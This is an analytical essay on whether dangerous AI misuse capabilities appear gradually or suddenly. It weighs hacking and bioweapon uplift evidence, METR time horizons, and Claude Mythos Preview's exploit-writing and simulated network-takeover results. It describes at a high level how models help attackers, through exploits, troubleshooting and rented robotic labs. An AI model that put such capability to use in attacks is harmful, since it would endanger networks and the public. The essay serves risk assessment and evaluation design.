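The leader may also keep its best model private. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, so secrecy usually delays the harm as well as the warning. But secrecy becomes dangerous when a company keeps several versions private and then releases a much stronger one, or when somebody steals it, because users and defenders would then face several steps of progress at once.

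Small harms can also go unnoticed. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but barely affect the economy until just before transforming it. A comment on that piece replies with a simple model in which AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces only about 1% as much. Total output roughly doubles over those four years, then doubles again in the next year. This just about counts as a slow takeoff, because a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. If AI output grew much faster, there would be no four-year doubling first.

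The same arithmetic applies to crime. If AI-assisted break-ins start at 1% of ordinary ones and triple every year, they reach 9% after two years and 81% after four. For the first two years, an ordinary fluctuation in crime could hide them. To count them separately, investigators would have to record whether the attacker used AI, which the attacker has reason to hide.

Officials might not respond well even to harms they noticed, as Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of ignored warnings suggest. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that very capable AI would probably cause massive economic and social changes before the greatest dangers appeared. If AI arrived gradually, a government might therefore be busy with those changes when the warnings came. According to the essay, a slow takeoff is still more likely to end well overall, but it is not unambiguously safer.

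### What would count against a gradual arrival

If attackers caused a disaster by using AI in a way that nobody had seen in tests or smaller attacks, that would be strong evidence against the gradual view, but it would come too late to be useful. Tests could provide earlier evidence against it if a model completed a whole harmful task when its predecessor, tested just as thoroughly, had failed at the first steps. One such result might be due to a quirk of the task, but several would be hard to explain that way.

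The argument from competition would also be weaker if one developer stayed more than a year ahead of everyone else, since nobody would be filling the gap behind it. It would be weaker too if a large gain came from a cheap tool that anyone could have added to an existing model long before, because dozens of companies would have missed a profitable improvement.

A lack of small harms is harder to interpret. Models may still be too weak to cause them, or investigators may be missing the use of AI. Models may also be good enough already, while would-be attackers lack something else. Gradualists can make their view easier to test by stating in advance which small harms they expect, and at what level of skill.

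## The case that capability is not what holds attackers back

Would-be attackers may be held back by a lack of materials, practical skill, money, accomplices or the wish to kill strangers, rather than by the limits of AI models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, provide a general framework for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society over decades, even if the models improve very quickly.

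### From a new method to a changed world

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption occurs when a person or company decides to use the product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread, which may require companies to reorganise and parliaments to change laws.

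Products need testing in the real world, which is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered games such as chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because a driving mistake can kill someone. Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, states flatly that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

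Most of this evidence concerns companies, and attackers are in a different position. A terrorist doesn't need a regulator's approval, and a fraudster can profit from a tool that fails nine times in ten. Economic statistics also describe the average company, but one unusually quick group could cause a disaster.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay highly but is much more worried than they are about AI's dangers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they concede that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. So they argue instead that misuse can be contained because defenders can often gain as much from a new capability as attackers do, and because society can block attacks at points outside the model.

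They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so a model's refusals are a weak defence. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message.

Elections offer some support for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many people expected AI to be used soon to manipulate elections, and that this had not happened. Models could already write propaganda in bulk, but attackers still needed an audience that trusted it. The evidence is imperfect because it is hard to measure what changed anyone's vote.

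### The skill that a recipe leaves out

The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that since the 1980s people have expected one new technology after another to put such weapons within reach of amateurs. She thinks they underestimate the importance of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down.

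One of her main examples is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists designed it at an institute in Russia, and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples. Production still took five years. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

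These were professionals backed by a superpower, so the case is strong evidence that good instructions are not enough. But the Soviet Union wanted a military weapon, and a terrorist might settle for much less. The staff also couldn't ask their documents questions. A model that helps its user work out why an experiment failed is somewhere between a document and a visiting colleague, and much of the dispute is about how close it comes to the colleague.

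Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an AI model doesn't come very close to giving attackers the skills they need. A beginner can't tell when the model is wrong, and even perfect instructions are no substitute for hands-on practice. Some skills are unconscious, and scientists pass them on without noticing over long periods of working together. Others belong to a team and tend to disappear when it breaks up. Fear of detection also leads covert groups to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

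She also objects that most assessments stop at the design of a microbe, which is not yet a weapon. A group still has to produce enough of it, keep it stable and find a way to spread it, and each stage requires different skills. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes could not overcome contamination problems.

### Distance to harm

The same model can help one person much more than another. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses ladders and gates to explain this in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how many people would die. The ladder is whatever the actor can draw on, such as expertise, money, equipment and accomplices. Everyone starts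 with part of a ladder, and a model can add some of the missing rungs.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an attack requires ten things and a model can supply three of them.

| Attacker | Already has | Gains from the model | Still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Trained biologist working alone | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Organised group with a laboratory | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| State weapons programme | 10 | 0 | 0 |

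A model helps the novice as much as the organised group, but the novice is still far from being able to attack, while the group can now do so. Even a group that is close can't attack, however, if the last thing it lacks is a material, which a model can't supply.

The state gains nothing in the table because it can already carry out this attack, but a model might let it attempt a worse one. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worries about AI helping even Russia to build things worse than any seen before. In a recent experiment, according to Musheno, experts used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 working viruses. The work required expertise, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice could hardly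 repeat it.

Motive also matters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as someone without particular expertise or access to resources. Most people who could make a dangerous pathogen presumably have no wish to use one. This mismatch protects the public, but a model can weaken that protection by bringing people who already want to kill closer to being able to.

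### Hacking needs no laboratory

Hackers don't face most of these barriers, and they can repeat a successful attack with almost no extra effort. Musheno adds that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as programming. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models completed many of the steps by themselves.

Resources still matter in attacks on the best-defended targets. According to an article in Lawfare, a national security publication, elite hackers often have plenty of unknown software flaws to choose from, and deception matters far more to them. A model that finds one more flaw adds little for such a group, but it could make a much bigger difference to a small gang that had never found one.

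Defenders can search their own systems with the same models, so the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence. Take a program with ten flaws. The defender finds and fixes each flaw with probability d, and the attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability a. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰

Suppose that a model raises d from 50% to 90% and a from 10% to 50%.

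| | Defender without the model | Defender with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without the model | 40% | 10% |
| Attacker with the model | 94% | 40% |

When both sides have the model, the attacker does no better than when neither had it. This exact tie comes from the numbers chosen here, and other numbers would favour one side. But if the attacker starts using the model a year before the defender, the program is almost defenceless for that year.

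Narayanan and Kapoor find an encouraging precedent in automated tools such as fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding software unusual inputs. These have been freely available and better than unaided humans at finding flaws for years, yet they became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing. They admit that the internet's early years were rougher, and that for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

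Dan Lahav objects in *The End-State Fallacy* (2026) that the long-run balance is a poor guide to the next few years, because AI is currently strengthening attack faster than defence. Lahav runs the security company Irregular, which may benefit from such concern. But according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars of cyber conflict also appear to lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage, though they have debated this for decades.

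The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find across the economy strengthens Lahav's objection. A hospital has to pay for a new tool, test each fix and install it without interrupting care, while an attacker can exploit a flaw the same day. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 patches, and patches don't protect anyone until they are installed. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, adds that energy, water and healthcare organisations have strong short-term incentives to stay connected and put off spending on resilience. Slower adoption of AI gives workers more time to adjust, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit outdated defences.

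### Whether the barriers will last

In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), Jassi Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Congress that some models now outperform expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers tacit and visual knowledge as well as textbook facts, so this is some evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the most immediate route to misuse is help with tasks such as reading the literature and troubleshooting experiments. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes three researchers, two of them from RAND, who say that the remaining barriers, such as access to laboratories, "are falling apart".

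However, a written question can test only the tacit knowledge that someone has put into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be written down, but denies that the rest can. Practical lab work is a better test, and laboratory trials with novices have so far shown less uplift than written tests would suggest.

AI agents might also take over some of the work of an organisation. Moulange told Transformer that he expects people to send biological questions to agents, which will run a set of specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Pannu describes robotic laboratories that reduce the expertise and labour needed at each step, including some that researchers can rent remotely. An agent with a rented robot could replace several members of a team, leaving a plotter with fewer people to recruit and trust. But the plotter would then depend on the laboratory's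 owner, who could check customers and keep records of their orders. Whether automation makes an attack easier would depend partly on how carefully owners did this.

Open-weight models could spread any such help quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor say the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available is "at most a few months, not years". They don't offer a measurement, and the gap may be different for a particular dangerous skill than for general ability. They use the short gap to argue against restricting models, since restrictions would gain little time. But a short gap also leaves little time to build the defences they recommend instead. An update to the US government's framework for screening synthetic DNA orders was due in August 2025, and Musheno reports that it was still unfinished a year later.

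At a meeting of over 50 experts, some participants stressed that tacit knowledge and the variability of experiments still constrain biology. But the Federation of American Scientists' account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), warns policymakers not to assume that today's bottlenecks will hold, and not to treat a model's impressive answers as proof of real-world capability.

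### What would refute the position

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long causal chain separates improvements in AI from their effects on society, a thesis they say many readers find "almost tautological". It is so broad that hardly any observation could refute it. The claim about attackers is easier to test. If novices with a model could complete a whole demanding laboratory procedure with harmless organisms, and similar novices with only the internet could not, tacit knowledge would be a much weaker barrier than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes. A real attack by a group with no trained members would be even stronger evidence, if investigators could establish what the model had contributed.

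For hacking, the position would be much weaker if losses rose steeply and stayed high among organisations using models as good as the attackers' for defence. If losses rose only among neglected targets, Lahav would be right about the transition, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the long run.

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor held that even self-improving AI would not overcome bottlenecks outside the AI system. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 conference talk, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

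Years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the position. Suppose AI tripled the rate of some catastrophic attack from one per century to three. The chance of seeing none in ten years would fall only from about 90% to 74%. Fraud and hacking are common enough that a change in their rate would be visible much sooner, but they are the crimes least limited by a shortage of materials or laboratory skill.

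## Do measured capabilities jump?

Researchers have argued since at least 2022 about whether language models' abilities jump as the models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models' scores could not have predicted them. In simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost every problem wrong until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

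Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. They rescored the GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by counting the changes needed to turn each answer into the right one. If the right answer is 94,310 and a model answers 94,210, an exact-match score is zero, the same as for gibberish, but their method counts a change of one digit.

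A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets about 8% of five-digit answers fully right, with an average of two wrong digits per answer. At 80% per digit, it gets 33% of answers fully right and averages one wrong digit, and at 95% it gets 77% fully right and averages 0.25 wrong digits. The share of fully correct answers, or exact-match score, rises sharply while the number of errors falls steadily. GPT-3's answers showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and his colleagues also tested the models on many more problems and found that some of the small models that had appeared to score zero had low but nonzero success rates. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

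All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure harm from misuse, because a program that nearly breaks into a bank gets its user nothing. However, scoring with partial credit gives earlier warning.

Testers can also try to make the jump appear in smaller models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave weak models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. The same method might reveal a dangerous ability early, but someone would first have to train a model to perform it.

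Some jumps remain even with better scoring. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, a copy either learned the skill or largely failed, with little in between, and the chance of learning it rose gradually with model size. A company that trains each frontier model only once sees just one of the possible results, so it may see a jump even though the chance of learning the skill rose smoothly. In their 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues found that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable such jumps are.

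### Faster progress since 2024

A trend can also bend without any single model standing out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a bend in four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date, to the early models only. It checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve that merely follows the noise in past data.

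Three of the measures had sped up: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in 2024. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. AI Impacts found the same combination of a one-off jump and a steeper trend in most of the older technologies whose growth rate changed sharply. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

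The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But it points out that the three accelerating measures are mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether an attack program works, but it can't check the results of most laboratory biology. The acceleration is therefore better evidence about future AI hacking abilities than about AI's future ability to help make bioweapons.

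METR's time horizon has the steepest trend. METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the revised measure, which includes more long tasks, confirms much faster improvement among models released since 2024. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Anthropic's models, puts the recent doubling time at roughly three months.

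The latest values are very imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The upper figure is 13 times the lower one, or 3.7 doublings. At three months per doubling, that is about 11 months of progress, so a jump of half a year could easily go undetected. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limit of its abilities. METR still had this problem in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

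The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The last difference matters for hacking, where a clumsy command can set off an alarm. Witkin also objects that METR estimated how long each task takes by timing a small, unrepresentative group of people.

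OpenAI's internal data support some of this criticism. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam examines the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason not to treat METR's trend as a forecast for messy work. However, an attacker may be able to choose only the tidy tasks.

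### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. The partners used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The model is a useful test case because several analysts have compared it with the earlier trend and reached very different conclusions.

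They all use roughly the same sum:

months ahead = (actual score − score the trend predicted) / (rise in the trend per month)

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests into a cyber version of the ECI. *How good is Mythos?* (Point Estimate blog, May 2026) compares Mythos with the trend on each test separately, then pools the results.

| Measure | Compared with | Months ahead of trend | Uncertainty |
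|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Leading models from all companies | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Point Estimate's pooled hacking tests | Leading models from all companies | 0.75 | 90th percentile: 2.6 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Anthropic's own models | 5 to 7 | Not given |
| Point Estimate's reconstructions of the ECI | Leading models from all companies | 1 to 2 | −1 to 4.5 across methods |
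| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Leading models from all companies | 10 | Many faulty problems |

The largest figure is the least reliable. OpenAI found in February 2026 that at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems were faulty, many because the automatic check rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score at most 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed over half of the faulty problems, and *How good is Mythos?* suggests the model had seen some of the solutions in training. Scores on this test had also barely moved for almost a year, which flattened the trend and made the same gain look like more months of progress.

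Noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two hacking estimates, since their ranges do not overlap. One cause is that Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview, then gave its partners a much stronger one in April. Epoch AI says the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that people often cited as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Microsoft's test also used the early version, which scored almost exactly what the trend predicted.

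The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later tried the April version on a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower. No model had completed Cooling Tower when *How good is Mythos?* appeared. The April version succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

Another cause is that some tests had become too easy. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program using a description of a real flaw. *How good is Mythos?* treats this test as the strongest evidence against a big jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI thinks both were near the highest achievable score, because some descriptions are too vague for any model to find the right flaw.

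The measured gap between the two models depends heavily on the ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could get. Analysts usually convert a success rate P into log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), because these rise linearly with skill if success follows a logistic curve. If the ceiling on CyberGym is 100%, the two models are 0.09 apart on this scale. If it were 85% (an invented figure), they would be 0.54 apart, six times as far. Epoch AI assumed a ceiling of 95%, which gives 0.12, but suspects the true ceiling is lower.

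The two analyses also combine tests differently. *How good is Mythos?* takes the median, so a model that is exactly on trend in four tests and a year ahead in the fifth shows no lead. An index gives the exceptional test some weight, and Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from big gains on a few tests, including two new ones about exploiting flaws in real software. The median is better than an index for judging whether a model is generally ahead, but worse for detecting a large gain in one dangerous skill.

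I put more weight on Epoch AI's estimate for the version that partners received, because that estimate includes harder tests that came out later. But its interval still ranges from a modest lead to a year's progress.

### A first success after 28 steps out of 32

AISI's other simulated attack, The Last Ones, shows how all-or-nothing scoring can still make progress look sudden. The attack takes 32 steps to break into and take over a company's network. Anthropic reported that an expert would need an estimated ten hours or more to complete it, and that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every earlier model scored zero. But Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had reached step 28 in its best attempt.

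The models also made very few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row, so an earlier model's score of zero doesn't prove that it couldn't do the task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is not meaningfully different from Mythos Preview's three. It was also four to five times cheaper per token, the unit of text that models process, so *How good is Mythos?* suggests that it might well do better than Mythos Preview on a fixed budget. An attacker who pays for computing would care about that comparison, but few tests report it.

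AISI warned that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once given access, but not whether it could break into a well-defended one.

### Ahead of whom, and since when?

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from a different set of tests, some of them internal. On this index, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models. On a reconstructed version of the public index, it was only one or two months ahead of every company's models.

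Both can be true, because a company that is four months behind the leader and then gains six months on its own trend ends up only two months ahead of everyone else. The comparison with all companies is the right one for judging when a dangerous capability will first appear anywhere. Anthropic's internal comparison is better for judging whether one developer can suddenly move faster, which matters if that developer is already in front.

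The scales are also in dispute. Naam used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to the public index, which made the jump look less impressive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* doubts the conversion because it gives at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, a score that doesn't match its public one. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Naam's conversion. *How good is Mythos?* made its own, using the models that appear on both indices, and got 1.6 months ahead, with a range from one month behind to four months ahead.

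How far Mythos Preview appears to be ahead of the trend also depends on the date assigned to it. Analysts dated other models from the day the public could first use them, but Mythos Preview had no such day, so they used its announcement date. A later date would have put it less far ahead, because the trend rises over time.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the analyst places the bend in the trend. Anthropic tried two places. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. If it bends at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The claim that Anthropic made "over eight months" of progress in two comes from the second figure. That figure rests on a jump of about eight points between two models, so anything unusual about either model directly affects it.

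### One jump or a steeper slope

If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, dangerous capabilities will arrive some months earlier than expected. If it marked the start of faster progress, every later warning period will also be shorter.

Early evidence favoured a single jump. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it was back on the old trend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cautioned that Mythos Preview was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt likewise guessed that the new generation owed much to larger or better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. But he estimated the computing power involved at about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly what the longer trend would predict. Anthropic credited human research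 for the gains it could identify and said it couldn't publish the details.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on scores for several unreleased Anthropic models. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

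dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. This was an informal exercise with few data points, but it shows that the data can be described without assuming a single growth rate. METR could publish little that would help decide between these descriptions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

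Faster growth would shorten warning time considerably more than a single jump would. In the earlier example with the shallow curve, a harmful task took 2.4 years to go from a 1% to a 10% success rate. If skill at that task grew 1.9 times as fast, this would take about 15 months. A single jump equal to six months of progress would leave at least 1.9 years.

### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

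A hacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses the weakness to do something the owner never intended. Epoch AI finds strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in writing exploits, and much weaker evidence that it was a leap in finding weaknesses.

Most of the tests in its cyber index measure exploitation. Anthropic's own trials gave similar results, with earlier models rarely able to turn a known flaw into full control over what a program runs, while Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw.

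The number of software flaws found also jumped, but this may reflect more spending on the search. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of use of its models, and a company that suddenly spends far more on looking will find more flaws with the same model. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, although recognising a flaw is easier when somebody points to the right piece of code.

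The software library curl offers a better comparison, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find. Some companies were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks, for example, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

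A model that can write an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking long lists of false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this ability, along with a better sense of which flaws matter most, may account for much of Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws.

This resembles the earlier example of an attack that lacked only one skill. If models could already find flaws but rarely exploit them, improving at exploitation alone would make complete attacks far more common.

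### A smoother measure, with surprises on top

Developers have another way to track progress. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity:

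L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the sample and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A lower L means better predictions. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, exp(−L) is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token |
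|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The seemingly small rise from 37% to 47% covers the progress from the first ChatGPT to new results in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and once it switched to the model at 0.76, that model produced one solution after another.

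This is some of the best recent testimony for the view that smooth progress can have abrupt results. But a problem is scored only as solved or unsolved, and the essay doesn't report whether the previous models had been getting closer. The public also can't tell how the ability grew between OpenAI's versions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that many things improve at the same time, so the lower perplexity may not have caused the breakthrough.

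Perplexity itself has recently fallen much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-running investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to work done by AI.

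Progress was uneven even in the slow period. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, which is over three and a half years' worth of progress at the slow rate, but there was then very little improvement until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) therefore suggests that the steep part reflects a backlog rather than a lasting acceleration. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, progress should slow when the backlog runs out, and a few more models would show whether it does.

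Perplexity can also miss large gains in capability. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours. Most of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture.

Comparisons across companies are harder still. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models, which was possible only because it had access to OpenAI's sample and split text into tokens the same way. Patel and Han (2026) avoided this kind of measure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* because their experiments varied the training data, and a model has an advantage on text that resembles what it learned from. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text after GPT-4, so the method varies even within its own series. It also reports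 the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### No natural unit

Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because there is no natural unit for how much more capable one model is than another. Temperature, by contrast, is measured in degrees, which relate to how much energy it takes to heat something.

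Suppose three successive models succeed at a task 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time. The success rate rises by 9 percentage points and then by only 0.9, but the failure rate falls by the same factor of ten each time. The first scale is more useful for estimating how many attacks will succeed, and the second for judging whether a hundred steps in a row will work. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order is consistent with the data, so analysts can make a jump appear or disappear by changing the scale.

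Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR's time horizon allows comparisons across very different tests. Its unit, hours of human work, at least has a meaning outside the test. But a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard for a model, and a terrorist may need help with only one short step that no manual explains. Converting a gain into months ahead of trend removes the arbitrary units, but the result still depends on the choice of scale, because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on another.

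### A test that could settle it

Measuring the success rate at a complete harmful task avoids most of this problem, because that rate is meaningful in itself. To see whether it jumps, a developer would have to save a copy of its model every few weeks, including copies it never releases. Independent testers would then have each copy attempt the same realistic attacks on simulated networks, with the same tools and dollar budget. The attacks should range from some that the weakest copy can complete to some that no model can, and testers should record how far each failed attempt gets.

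Ten attempts per attack would be far too few, because a model with a 1% success rate fails all ten about 90% of the time. It takes roughly 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That would be expensive for attacks that take a model many hours, but without that many attempts, testers could easily mistake a low success rate for no ability at all in the early period, when a warning is most useful.

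Before each test, forecasters would publish a range for each success rate, using the step-by-step results of the earlier copies. If the success rates for several complete attacks rose well above their ranges between two copies only weeks apart, that would be strong evidence for a sudden arrival. If the rates stayed within their ranges, that would support the gradual view. The rates might also rise steeply but as forecast, and people could then prepare for the abrupt change. Testers should rerun the old copies whenever a better tool comes out, to tell an improvement in the tool from one in the model.

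Only the developers have the copies. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders see scores for unreleased models but may then withhold most of the useful evidence. The developer would therefore have to agree before the first test that the forecasts and success rates will be public, whatever they are.

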